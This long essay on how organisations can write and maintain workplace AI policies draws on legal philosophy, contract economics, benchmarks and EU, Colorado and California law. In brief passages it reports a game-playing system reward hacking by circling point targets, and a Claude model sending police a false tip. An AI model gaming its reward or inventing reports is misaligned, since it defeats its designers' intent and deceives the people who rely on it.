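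### Rules that expect to change

Lanzolla and colleagues propose "adaptive governance", in which an organisation continually revises its controls. They interviewed senior people at Microsoft, Barclays, Lloyds, Danske Bank, Nasdaq, the financial software firm Kyriba and Abu Dhabi's finance department between 2022 and 2025, and drew on public documents from more than 40 other financial institutions.

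Their advice begins with matching controls to the system. A system with a fixed model and a narrow job, such as scoring loan applications, mainly needs tests and clear limits before launch. Systems that keep learning while in use also need regular checks that their results are still acceptable. If a system's decisions affect many departments, somebody needs to trace where an error would spread. Before one organisation approved a new lending model, for example, its risk team ran it on 100 existing client files. Relationship managers compared the results with their own judgement, and the model's builders investigated every disagreement.

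The second element is to build controls into the work. At one global bank, a committee recorded the risk tier of each approved use, the checks that tier required and who could approve changes. The bank then wrote these requirements into its credit-approval system. A relationship manager can't skip a validation step because the software won't continue without it, and an exception needs signatures from both the business and the risk department. This nearly removes the control lag for the current rule, but it could lengthen the lag for the next one, because someone has to reprogram the credit system as well as edit a document.

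The third element is learning from what goes wrong. Specific people have the job of reviewing incidents and near misses and using what they find to revise policies and limits. At the insurer, a near miss would be the flood cover sentence that a handler deleted before sending the letter. Near misses are much more common than harmful errors and happen sooner, so reviewing them shortens the knowledge lag.

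The interviews show that large banks can work this way, but not that banks which do so have fewer accidents, because the researchers didn't compare them with other banks. Most of the detailed examples also involve systems that do one task with a measurable result. A bank can compare a lending decision with an expert's view of the same file, but it has no similar list of correct answers for everything staff might ask a chat assistant.

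Lanzolla and colleagues accept that some errors will get through and concentrate on detecting and correcting them. That is sensible for a mistaken fraud alert, which an analyst can close, but much less reassuring for a deleted database. Collingridge's own answer to the dilemma was to favour decisions that people can later correct. An employer can apply this by letting people experiment where mistakes are reversible and using its slowest and strictest review where they aren't.

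### Reviews that follow events

Most policies have a fixed review date, usually once a year. If the supplier changes the model at a random point in the year, the next review is six months away on average. Quarterly reviews would cut that to about six weeks, but they would take four times the effort, and most would lead to few changes.

Certain events can trigger a review instead, such as a new model behind an approved tool, a new feature that can take actions, an incident or near miss, or a relevant change in the law. Repeated exceptions are a useful trigger too. If the privacy officer has let five teams put restricted data into the same assistant, the rule no longer matches what the organisation does, and the officer should either change it or stop granting exceptions.

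Such reviews have to be small. If organisations reviewed the whole policy for every new model, staff would never know which version applied. When the model behind the "summarise" button changes, the insurer only needs to repeat its fifty-letter test and decide about that button.

An event can trigger a review only if somebody notices it. An organisation can use its contracts to ask suppliers to announce new features and model changes in advance, and can name one person to read the announcements. It should also keep the annual review to catch changes that nobody noticed.

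### The case for waiting

Some delay is useful. Collingridge's dilemma implies that the people who write the earliest rules know the least, and a bad rule can last a long time once an organisation has trained staff in it and built software around it. An employer that banned AI from all written work in early 2023 would have had to reverse the ban later, and meanwhile its staff would have learned to hide their use of AI. MemberOrg's hurried first guidelines, which stayed in place for about two years, are a milder example.

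Waiting also lets an organisation learn from other people's mistakes. A council that writes its rules on agents after reading about PocketOS will probably think to cover cloud keys, which it probably wouldn't have done in 2024.

The argument for waiting works best when harm is reversible and habits form slowly. It suits the question of which tasks a social worker may give to an approved assistant, because the council won't know the answer until some social workers have tried, and it can stop a task that turns out badly. It doesn't justify delaying the interim notice, because the reason for keeping patients' records out of public chatbots was clear before anyone had used one.

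An organisation that delays writing a rule can claim to be learning whether or not it is, so what it does during the delay matters. The Finnish think tank Demos Helsinki recommends responding to Collingridge's dilemma with experimental governance, in which the people affected by a technology work with its developers and regulators from the start. A small organisation can do something similar by issuing a provisional rule that expires on a stated date and naming someone to collect cases until then. If a social worker asks in March whether the assistant may draft care plans, the council can answer "yes, for these two teams, until September, and tell us what it gets wrong". The council commits to much less than it would with a permanent rule, and the social worker doesn't have to wait for one.

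## Why can no rulebook cover every case?

A council that lets two teams of social workers draft care plans with an AI tool until September has settled one use of one tool. An employer might have 12 approved tools, 30 common tasks, 5 data classes and 4 possible audiences for the output (the employee alone, colleagues, customers and the public), which makes 12 × 30 × 5 × 4 = 7,200 combinations. A working group that spent six minutes on each would need 720 hours, and every new tool would add 600 combinations.

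Writing the rules is easier than these numbers suggest, because one sentence can settle many combinations. "Nobody may put restricted data into any AI tool" deals with 1,440 of the 7,200, and a few dozen well-chosen sentences could cover the rest. But even if the employer had only one tool and one task, somebody would still have to decide whether a particular letter is "restricted", and whether the assistant is "summarising" it or giving advice.

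### Vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic account of this problem in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Hart imagined a rule that no vehicle may enter a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, buses and motorcycles, but it is much less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car, which share only some features with the plain cases. Hart called this the "open texture" of rules. A general term may work smoothly in ordinary cases, but at some point it becomes unclear whether the term applies. Definitions reduce the uncertainty but can't remove it, because they also consist of general words. For example, an employer that defines "confidential" as "likely to harm someone if disclosed" will soon have to say what counts as harm.

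Hart thought that rule-makers don't know all the combinations of facts the future will bring, and that their aims are partly unsettled as a result. The people who banned vehicles from the park had decided that quiet was worth more than drivers' convenience, but not whether it was worth more than children's pleasure in toy cars, because nobody had raised the question.

The unsettled aim is the more awkward problem for an employer. An insurer's committee might forbid staff to put customers' medical reports into the assistant, after weighing privacy against the few minutes that a summary saves. Then a blind claims handler asks to use the assistant to read scanned reports aloud. The committee now has to weigh privacy against a colleague's ability to do the job. Rereading the rule or asking what the committee meant won't help, because the committee had no view on this question when it wrote the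 rule.

One way to avoid such choices is to fix the meaning of a word and apply it whatever the consequences. Hart called this attitude formalism, and objected that it settles future questions "in advance, but also in the dark". For example, if an employer bans AI tools and, to be safe, defines them as "any software that uses machine learning", the ban probably covers its spam filter too.

Teaching by example has the same weakness. Hart described a father who takes off his hat when he enters a church and tells his son that this is the right way to behave. The boy still has to work out whether it matters which hand he uses, or whether he may put the hat back on once inside. Similarly, staff who watch a super user delete a tenant's name before drafting a letter to a landlord have to guess whether that was the point of the demonstration or just a habit.

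Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, thought Hart had conceded too little. Schauer (2008) revisits their exchange, which began in 1958, in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*. Fuller asked whether the rule would exclude a military truck, in perfect working order, that a group of patriots wanted to mount on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, yet Fuller doubted that the rule excluded it. He was challenging Hart's view of clear cases, since the two had little to disagree about in borderline ones. If Fuller was right, nobody can apply even the plainest rule without knowing its purpose.

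An office rule can apply even where it does little good. Suppose a press officer at Eindhoven's council asks a public chatbot to shorten a speech in which the mayor thanks a volunteer by name. The speech is already on the council's website. A name is personal data, so a ban on putting personal data into public AI websites covers this case as worded, although it does little to protect the volunteer.

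If the press officer may ignore the wording because the purpose isn't at stake, so may a social worker with a long file and a deadline, who can sincerely argue that a careful summary protects the family. But if the council holds both to the wording, it will forbid some harmless things. Schauer suggests that the Hart–Fuller debate was really about how formal a legal system should be, and that systems can reasonably differ in this. An employer can also be stricter on some subjects than others. It can insist on the wording where a mistake is irreversible, as with personal data or an agent's access to live systems, and let people reason from the purpose elsewhere. Where the wording is binding, the press officer would have to ask for an exception, which takes longer but leaves the rule intact for the social worker.

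According to Schauer, Hart also meant his example as an argument against the legal realists, who he believed had studied so many difficult appeals that they thought all law uncertain. Karl Llewellyn, a realist who saw this danger, wrote that litigated cases resemble the mass of disputes about as much as "homicidal mania or sleeping sickness" resembles normal life. A working group sees a similarly unrepresentative sample. It hears from people who were unsure enough to ask, but not from staff who tidied up hundreds of meeting notes without needing to. The group may therefore believe that its policy is hopelessly vague when it settles nearly every case. It can also think the policy is clearer than it is, because people who confidently misread it don't ask either.

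### What contracts leave out

Economists reached a similar conclusion by studying contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) summarises their argument that, in practice, nobody can write a complete contract, which would specify what a worker receives for every action in every possible situation. Even "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200" omits what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

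Several of the reasons that economists give for incomplete contracts also apply to AI policies, even carefully written ones. The people writing a policy fail to think of every situation, and they may decide that some they do think of are too rare to be worth a paragraph. They also leave out terms that nobody could enforce, such as "Use AI for inspiration only", since a manager can't tell from a finished report where the ideas came from.

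Some gaps are deliberate. The two sides may expect to know more later, and so leave a question for renegotiation or for a third party such as a court. A provisional rule with an expiry date is a planned gap. Other gaps are strategic. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe contracts left incomplete because one side knows about a missing case and would lose by mentioning it. An employee who has found a useful way to use the assistant that no rule covers has the same reason to keep quiet, because asking might lead to a ban. The employer has to make asking less risky, because better drafting can't fix this kind of gap.

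If every contract has gaps, someone needs the authority to decide the cases it doesn't cover. In the 1980s the economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore argued that control should go to the side whose decisions outside the contract have the bigger effect on what the two produce together. By that reasoning, a social worker should decide how to reword an assistant's draft letter, because its quality depends mostly on someone who knows the family. The privacy officer should decide where the family's data may go, because a wrong choice affects the council and the family far more than it affects the social worker.

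Later models suggest that two ways of filling the gaps can backfire. One is to check everything. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish the right to decide from the practical ability to do so, which depends on information. In their model, a worker has less reason to find things out if the boss has both the right and the information to overrule them. A super user whose every proposal goes back to a well-briefed committee may likewise stop investigating. The result is theoretical, and nobody seems to have tested it on super users.

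Employers may also be tempted to write rules about whatever they can measure. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that rewarding measurable work can pull effort away from work that is hard to measure. In their example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores spends more time on test practice. Similarly, an employer that audits whether staff label AI-assisted documents, but cannot audit whether they checked the facts, may end up with many documents that are correctly labelled but contain mistakes.

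Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use contracts to explain a problem in AI itself. A developer using reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, has to specify which outcomes earn the reward, and that specification is incomplete for much the same reasons as a contract. When OpenAI rewarded a system for the points it scored in a boat-racing game, the system learned to circle the targets that earned points without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that such errors are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

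"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" describes a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each box. When somebody later puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. A person whose contract mentioned only boxes would walk round the vase, knowing that breaking it could mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed. Law and custom add these terms to the contract without anyone writing them down.

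Every AI policy for staff relies on such unwritten terms. No employer writes "do not send the police an invented witness statement", but that sentence might have stopped the Claude model that sent the Philadelphia police a false tip. Current models have learned a great deal about human customs from text and usually follow them, but not dependably.

No general instruction would close the gap either. "Change as little as possible" might protect the vase, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that the boxes might hold medical equipment for trauma patients, in which case nobody cares about the vase. Or the patients might believe that the vase is sacred and that breaking it will make them worse. They propose building systems that can consult the norms of the people around them, which they offer as a conjecture and a research programme.

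### When a fixed rule is worth writing

Since an employer can't close every gap, it has to choose which ones to close. A bright-line rule is one whose application is fixed in advance, such as "no patient data in this tool". A judgement standard is a norm that people apply case by case, such as "check the output with reasonable care". (Lawyers call this a "standard", which is easily confused with published standards such as ISO/IEC 42001.) *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) analyses the choice between them in economic terms. It argues that a rule gets its content before people act, while a judgement standard gets its content afterwards, when somebody judges what they did.

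Working out the answer in advance takes more effort, but each later decision is quicker. Let n be how often the case arises before the rule goes out of date. Let C_r be the cost of drafting the rule and C_s the cost of drafting the standard, and let a_r and a_s be the cost of each decision under them. The rule costs C_r + n × a_r in total and the standard costs C_s + n × a_s, so the rule is cheaper when

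n(a_s − a_r) > C_r − C_s

For example, drafting a bright-line rule on customers' complaint letters might take 40 hours, including legal review, and drafting a judgement standard 8. Looking up the rule takes 0.1 hours each time, while thinking through the standard takes 0.5. The rule costs 32 hours more to draft and saves 0.4 hours per decision, so it breaks even after 32 ÷ 0.4 = 80 cases. If ten such cases arise every month, the result depends on how long the rule lasts:

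| Rule lasts | Cases | Total hours with the rule | Total hours with the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 60 | 46 | 38 |
| 8 months | 80 | 48 | 48 |
| 12 months | 120 | 52 | 68 |

A rule takes less time overall than a standard if it lasts a year, but more if it lasts only six months. The speed at which tools change therefore matters a great deal in choosing the form of a policy, even if the policy is not late. Good notes can make up for a short-lived rule. If the first version lasts only six months but the committee can revise it in 10 hours because it kept the old cases and its reasons, the rule takes 62 hours over the year, which is still less than the standard.

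The calculation also shows why writing a rule for each of the 7,200 combinations would be a mistake. If staff made 2,000 decisions a month, spread evenly, each combination would come up about once every three and a half months and take 24 years to reach 80 cases. Real decisions cluster, so a few combinations, such as summarising internal documents in the main assistant, probably reach 80 cases within weeks, and those are worth writing rules for.

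Employers may misjudge the trade-off because drafting and interpretation fall to different people. The committee notices the 40 hours it spends drafting, but nobody tracks the half-hours that employees spend working out what a standard requires. Many employees will skip that work and guess. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to follow an existing rule than a standard whose content is decided later, because the rule is easier to consult.

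The formula leaves out mistakes, which can shift the result in either direction. Suppose a data breach takes 100 hours to deal with, and one decision in 200 leads to a breach under the standard but only one in 1,000 under the rule. Breaches then add an average of 0.5 hours to each decision under the standard and 0.1 under the rule, so the break-even point falls from 80 cases to 40. Now suppose no breach is possible, but the rule is crude and blocks useful work in one case out of five, wasting two hours each time. The average time per decision under the rule rises from 0.1 to 0.5 hours, the same as under the standard, so the rule never makes up for the time spent drafting it.

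An employer can make a rule less crude by adding exceptions. Kaplow treats this as separate from the choice between rules and standards, since a rule can be either simple or complicated. The rule "No complaint letters in the assistant" takes a minute to write. A version that allows letters that are more than a year old and contain no names or health details will be wrong less often, but it takes longer to draft and apply.

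### Why a list of safe tasks is unreliable

People often can't find the boundary between the tasks AI does well and the ones it does badly, as Dell'Acqua and colleagues showed in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. This makes it hard to write the rule many employers would like, which is a list of tasks that AI does well. The researchers ran the experiment with the Boston Consulting Group in 2023, when generative AI had been public for less than a year (Harvard, 2026), and *Organization Science* published the paper in March 2026.

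Researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting. One set of tasks, 18 steps in developing and launching a new product, suited the model. On these, consultants with AI finished 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of about 40% higher quality. The other task was a business case that required combining a spreadsheet with interview notes, and the researchers had designed it so that the model would fail. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% got it right, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with AI.

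The researchers called the boundary "jagged" because tasks that seemed similarly difficult, even within the same piece of work, fell on different sides of it. The drop in correct answers doesn't measure how often office workers meet tasks beyond the boundary, since the researchers chose one deliberately. The boundary they found is also out of date by now. The question is whether better models have made it regular enough for a rulebook to list the tasks on each side.

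*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that Google researchers published in November, tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four closely related versions, and each model answered every question six times. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. The researchers also calculated how often a model would get all four versions right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

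These percentages aren't error rates for office work, because the researchers kept only questions on which at least one model had failed during development, and gave the models no tools. Individual human volunteers solved 90.8% of the original questions in the final set, below the best models' score on a single try. The benchmark is useful to an employer because of how the failures were distributed.

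A failure on one version was a weak guide to failure on the next. Among the 12 best models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, the model failed just one version and answered the other three correctly every time. An insurer that tests its assistant on one chart from a surveyor's report therefore has only weak evidence for adding "reading charts" to its safe list. On average across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time. The other half came from questions that it sometimes got right, and a single test will often miss those failures.

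The committee will also misjudge which tasks are easy for a model if it goes by what people find easy. Kelly and colleagues compared people and models across 19 types of question and found that the types people found harder tended to be easier for models (a correlation of −0.64). People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always solved. Counting objects and reading text in images were easy for people but among the tasks where models were least accurate. A manager who wouldn't trust an assistant with complicated reasoning, but would let it count the broken windows in a photo of storm damage, may be wrong on both counts.

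Even a well-tested list applies only to a particular set-up. Many products let the user choose how much a model reasons before it answers. When the researchers changed this setting from high to low on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its 16-in-a-row score on mathematical and step-by-step tasks fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, while its score on visual tasks barely changed. The entry "Gemini may do calculations" would therefore be reasonable at the high setting but not at the low one.

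The benchmark does support a list of tasks to distrust. About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, and the nine best models did clearly better on families of text-only questions (83% to 97%) than on those with images (64% to 89%). A warning about counting things in photographs is therefore reasonable for now. Promising that some other task is safe is much harder to justify, and an employee who relies on the promise may stop checking. A more sensible way to decide how much checking a task needs is to ask who will rely on the result and how easily someone could spot a mistake.

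### Fifteen cases and twenty universities

*Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (Poudyal, 2026) measured how often written AI rules give an answer. It took 15 short descriptions of a student using generative AI and checked each against the public rules of 20 Australian universities, for a total of 300 classifications. Twelve of the descriptions combined four amounts of AI help (an outline, rewritten language, one paragraph, a major draft) with three kinds of disclosure (full, none, a false declaration). The other three covered finding sources with AI and then checking them, submitting references that AI had invented, and using AI where the assignment explicitly banned it.

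Poudyal collected the rules, 59 binding documents and 79 pieces of official guidance, on 21 and 22 July 2026. The rules clearly prohibited the conduct in 120 of the 300 classifications (40.0%). Another 97 (32.3%) were potential breaches, meaning that a relevant rule existed but its reach was unclear. The rules permitted the conduct with conditions in 27 (9.0%), and 56 (18.7%) were indeterminate because the documents were insufficient or contradictory. None was clearly permitted, but this makes the rules look stricter than they were, because the category required direct and unconditional permission. A university that allowed AI once a lecturer had agreed didn't count.

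The answers depended heavily on the case. This selection shows the number of universities in each category:

| What the student did | Permitted with conditions | Potential breach | Clearly prohibited | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used an AI outline and disclosed it | 4 | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| Had AI rewrite the language and disclosed it | 5 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Submitted a major AI draft without disclosing it | 1 | 8 | 11 | 0 |
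| Found sources with AI, then checked them | 3 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| Submitted references that AI had invented | 0 | 8 | 11 | 1 |
| Used an AI outline, disclosed it, but the assignment banned AI | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The universities disagreed most about disclosed rewriting and a disclosed AI paragraph, which both scored 0.801 on Poudyal's measure of disagreement, normalised Shannon entropy. The measure is 0 if all the universities fall into one category and 1 if they spread evenly over all five. The case of checked sources scored 0.381 because most universities had no answer for it. When the assignment itself banned AI, all 20 sets of rules prohibited a disclosed outline, so the score was 0. Without that ban, the rules at 11 universities did not settle whether the same outline was allowed.

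The rules were clearest about text the student kept and vaguest about help that left no trace in the final essay. Workplace rules may have a similar gap. A policy on "AI-generated content" covers a letter an assistant drafted, but perhaps not a decision it helped someone think through.

Whether or not the student disclosed that AI had rewritten the language, 14 of the 20 universities fell into the same category. Some universities prohibit AI unless somebody has given permission, so disclosure doesn't help. Others generally allow it if the student acknowledges it. An employer that tells staff to "be open about using AI" has to clarify whether they also need permission, because staff may reasonably think that openness is enough.

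The 18.7% share of indeterminate results depends on which cases Poudyal chose. Three of the 15 (the disclosed and undisclosed outlines and the checked sources) produced 38 of the 56 indeterminate results. With more cases about invented references and fewer about outlines, the share would have been much lower.

The categories assigned also depended on who did the coding. Poudyal did the main coding with help from an AI agent and reviewed 201 of the 300 classifications by hand. A second person then coded 75 of them without AI and without seeing the first results. The two agreed on 43, or 57.3%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.395 (95% confidence interval 0.244 to 0.539), where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. That kappa implies that chance alone would have produced about 29% agreement.

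Most of the 32 disagreements fell at two boundaries. In 11 cases the first coder saw a potential breach where the second saw a clear prohibition. In ten, the first found no answer where the second found permission with conditions, while only three cases moved the other way, from potential breach to indeterminate. The second coder would therefore probably have put the indeterminate share below 18.7%. The disagreements also suggest that the rules are hard to interpret, because the coders often differed on what the documents allowed even with a codebook and time to read, which a student the night before a deadline doesn't have.

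The study tests rules for students, and a university restricts AI partly because it needs evidence that the student has learned something. An employer usually doesn't mind who wrote the first draft of a memo, so the study's percentages don't carry over to staff policies, but its method does. A working group could write 15 cases from its own workplace, ask several employees to answer them separately using the policy, and see where their answers differ. That would take an afternoon and test the policy before an incident occurs.

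### Bright lines, defaults and someone to ask

Fixed rules are still useful, and Hart thought that most of law consists of rules that people can apply to themselves without asking an official. Such rules work well when one feature of a situation matters so much that hardly anything else could change the answer. Legislators can forbid killing in advance, without relying on a general standard such as "show due respect for human life", because the exceptions, such as self-defence, are few and easy to describe. Similarly, it is hard to think of circumstances that would justify pasting patients' records into a public chatbot, so an employer that bans it outright gives up very little.

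Bright lines also suit choices that are fairly arbitrary but that everyone needs to make the same way. Hart's example is which side of the road people drive on. For many employers, the choice of AI assistant is like this. Two products may be about equally good, but if half the staff use each, the employer has to check two contracts and keep two sets of instructions.

Vague standards put more risk on the individual than bright lines do, though they look more generous. Hart observed that someone who must take "reasonable care" may learn what that required only when a court finds that they failed to take it. An employee told to "use AI responsibly" is in the same position. Disciplinary hearings are also normally private, whereas courts publish their reasons, so the next employee cannot learn from the case and has only the same vague instruction. MemberOrg's guidelines had this fault because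 they left staff to assess the risks for themselves.

In Hart's account, negligence law can rely on a vague standard because the situations it covers, though varied, are familiar from common experience. Most adults have some idea of what careful driving looks like, but far fewer have a settled idea of how carefully to check an AI summary of a 60-page medical report. One sensible colleague might say to skim it and another to compare every line. A standard that relies on judgement should therefore work better as staff gain shared experience, which is a reason to circulate worked examples and near misses with it.

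Hart also describes a fairer way to use a vague standard. When a legislature can't define a "safe system" of work in advance, it may let a specialist body define the term for each industry and delay penalties until that body has done so. Similarly, an employer can wait to discipline anyone under "use AI responsibly" until somebody has told staff what the phrase means for their kind of work. The employer could still punish deliberate dishonesty and breaches of clear rules.

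A default, which applies when no rule mentions the case, closes the remaining gaps more crudely. In Poudyal's study, the binding documents of Curtin University and RMIT University did not address generative AI in any of the 15 cases. Curtin's guidance required written permission by default, and only one of its 15 cases was indeterminate. RMIT's guidance sent students to their course requirements and gave no answer for courses that had none, which left 10 of the 15 indeterminate. Two universities can't prove a general effect, but a rule requiring written permission gives students an answer even when their lecturer hasn't said anything, while telling them to ask the lecturer does not.

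An employer can set different defaults for different data classes. If approved tools are open for public and internal information unless a rule forbids it, and closed for the other three classes unless a rule allows it, then 2,880 of the 7,200 combinations are permitted. Every combination has an answer, including those nobody thought of, though some of the answers will be wrong. If permission takes weeks, a closed default will also lead people with deadlines to use their phones instead. The case for a closed default is stronger for agents than for staff, because an employer can't count on an agent to supply the unwritten terms.

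Defaults therefore need a person who can change the answer quickly, and that person's authority needs limits. Hart compares a judge to the official scorer in a game. Players can usually keep score themselves, but the scorer settles disputes, and the scorer's decision is final. The scorer still has a duty to apply the scoring rule, though, and can apply it wrongly. If the score were whatever the scorer liked, the players would be playing a different game, which Hart calls "scorer's discretion".

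A privacy officer who rules on AI requests should be a scorer in this sense. The ruling settles what the claims handler may do today, and the officer records it with a reason that refers to the policy, so that others can check whether the next ruling is consistent with this one. Once a question has come up often enough to pass the break-even point, the officer can turn the rulings into a bright-line rule, which will be easier to draft because the difficult cases are already on file. Staff also need a way to appeal, although Hart points out that appeals have to end with someone, who can also make mistakes.

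## What do laws and published standards require an organisation to write down?

The law already settles some of the questions a privacy officer faces when ruling on AI requests. Most of that law governs the records an organisation keeps, what it tells people and whom it puts in charge, and very little of it requires a document called an AI policy.

### The EU AI Act in December 2026

The AI Act takes effect in stages, and in July 2026 the EU changed the timetable. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July. It postponed the rules on high-risk systems but, as the law firm Steptoe points out, not the duties that already applied. For an organisation that uses AI, the position is now this:

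| Duty | Article | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff's AI literacy | 4 | In force since February 2025, softened in July 2026 |
| Avoid banned practices | 5 | In force since February 2025, with two more bans since 2 December 2026 |
| Disclose deepfakes and some published AI text | 50 | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Use high-risk systems in listed areas, such as recruitment, under set conditions | 26 | Postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
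| The same for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 26 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

Article 4 originally required organisations to do their best to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy. Under the new text, they have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" but needn't guarantee any particular level. The measures have to take account of what staff already know and how they will use the system, so a claims handler and an engineer who runs agents probably need different training. Article 4 doesn't mention records, but an employer with no list of its courses would struggle to show an inspector that it had taken any measures.

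Article 5 is one of the few legal provisions that name tasks nobody may give to AI. An employer may not use AI to infer its employees' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, or to work out from biometric data such as face images whether someone belongs to a trade union. The two new bans cover sexual images of real people made without their consent and child sexual abuse material. An organisation that uses AI breaks these two bans only if it uses a system to produce such material, and the European Union states in the preamble that accidental output doesn't count. Employers can copy the Article 5 bans into their policies almost word for word.

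Article 26 has the longest list of duties. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. It must use relevant input data, monitor the system, report serious incidents, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If the system helps make decisions about people, the organisation must tell them. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on those workers.

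The EU postponed these duties partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. According to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research service briefing updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management at companies that provide AI systems, in October 2026. Raposo, who thinks the Act asks too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendments are more cosmetic than real and that Brussels has only given itself more time.

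The cutoff for exempting older systems moved with the deadline. If a supplier first sold a type of high-risk system before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Because the date of the first sale counts, a firm could buy such a system in 2029 and still be outside Article 26, provided that the design has not changed significantly since the cutoff. Suppliers rarely leave AI products unchanged for that long, so the customer needs to know when the design changes. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

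### Colorado and California

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but repealed it in May 2026, weeks before it would have taken effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI might delay the new law (*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026), but in late November practitioners were still preparing for the January date.

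According to the law firm Lathrop GPM, Colorado's old law centred on risk management and impact assessments, while the new one centres on disclosure and the rights of the person affected. An employer in Colorado therefore no longer has to prepare for a state-mandated risk programme, but it must keep records for three years after each decision that the Act covers.

California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day, under the state's privacy law. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares the two regimes, which differ a good deal for an employer that uses software to choose whom to hire:

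| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Any organisation doing business in the state, including non-profits | Businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue |
| Which systems | Those whose output materially influences the decision | Those that substantially replace human decision-making |
| Before the decision | A short notice, which can be a public one | A detailed notice, including how the system works and the right to opt out |
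| After a rejection | An explanation within 30 days, a way to correct wrong data, and human review where commercially reasonable | Information on request about how the system reached its output |
| Opting out | No such right | An opt-out or a human appeal, except for a hiring tool that only assesses ability, works, and doesn't discriminate unlawfully |

Suppose an employer's software ranks applicants and a manager reads each application before choosing. Colorado's law would cover the ranking if it affected who got the job. California's rules wouldn't cover it if the manager understood the output, analysed it along with the other information, and had the authority to decide differently. In California the most useful document may therefore be one showing that the manager meets these conditions. An employer that relies on the exception for hiring tools would need test results showing that the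 tool works and doesn't discriminate.

In Colorado, an acceptable use policy can also help determine whether the law covers a chat tool. The tool falls outside the law if nobody intends it for decisions about matters such as jobs, loans or housing, and if an acceptable use policy prohibits using its output in them. The law doesn't specify whether the supplier's policy or the employer's counts, so an employer would be wise to include the prohibition in its own. That wouldn't help much if its recruiters used the tool to rank candidates anyway, because they would then intend it for hiring decisions.

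Enforcement is likely to be light at first. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and an organisation usually gets 60 days to fix a violation. The legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 to implement the Act in 2026–27, assuming it needs an extra 0.4 of a full-time post. The detailed rules were still in draft in October, when the department promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, the US Chamber of Commerce (Crenshaw, 2026) objected that this promise wasn't binding and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The privacy group EPIC and two consumer organisations asked for stronger rules.

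### Older duties

Most of what an organisation must write down about AI comes from laws older than chat assistants. The Digital Omnibus left the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, in force for personal data in AI systems. The GDPR requires an organisation to keep a record of what it does with personal data, have a contract with any supplier that handles the data on its behalf, and give notices to the people concerned. If the use is likely to put people at high risk, the organisation must also complete a data protection impact assessment before the use begins. Eindhoven's council had to report its leak under these rules, as it would have if staff had uploaded the same files to an ordinary file-sharing site.

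In law firms, professional confidentiality governs whether a lawyer may paste a client's file into an AI assistant. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, concludes that a lawyer needs the client's informed consent, not just a standard clause in the engagement letter, before putting confidential information into a tool that learns from what users enter. The opinion also calls for managing lawyers to set clear policies on generative AI, so law firms are among the few organisations whose professional guidance points directly to a written AI policy. The opinion is advisory, and each state's rules bind its lawyers.

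Banks had to explain why they refused credit long before AI. Regulation B, which implements the American law against discrimination in lending, requires a bank to give a refused applicant specific reasons, and saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. A bank that uses AI to assess loans must therefore be able to explain the system's reasons in a letter. Colorado's law lets a lender use one notice to meet its own requirements and Regulation B's, if the notice satisfies both.

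Bank supervisors also expect banks to list the statistical models they use and have them independently validated. It is less clear how far this applies to generative AI. According to Monitaur, which sells AI governance software, the supervisory letter SR 26-2 leaves generative and agentic AI out of model risk management. If so, banks have a settled review process for credit models but need to design their own for chat assistants.

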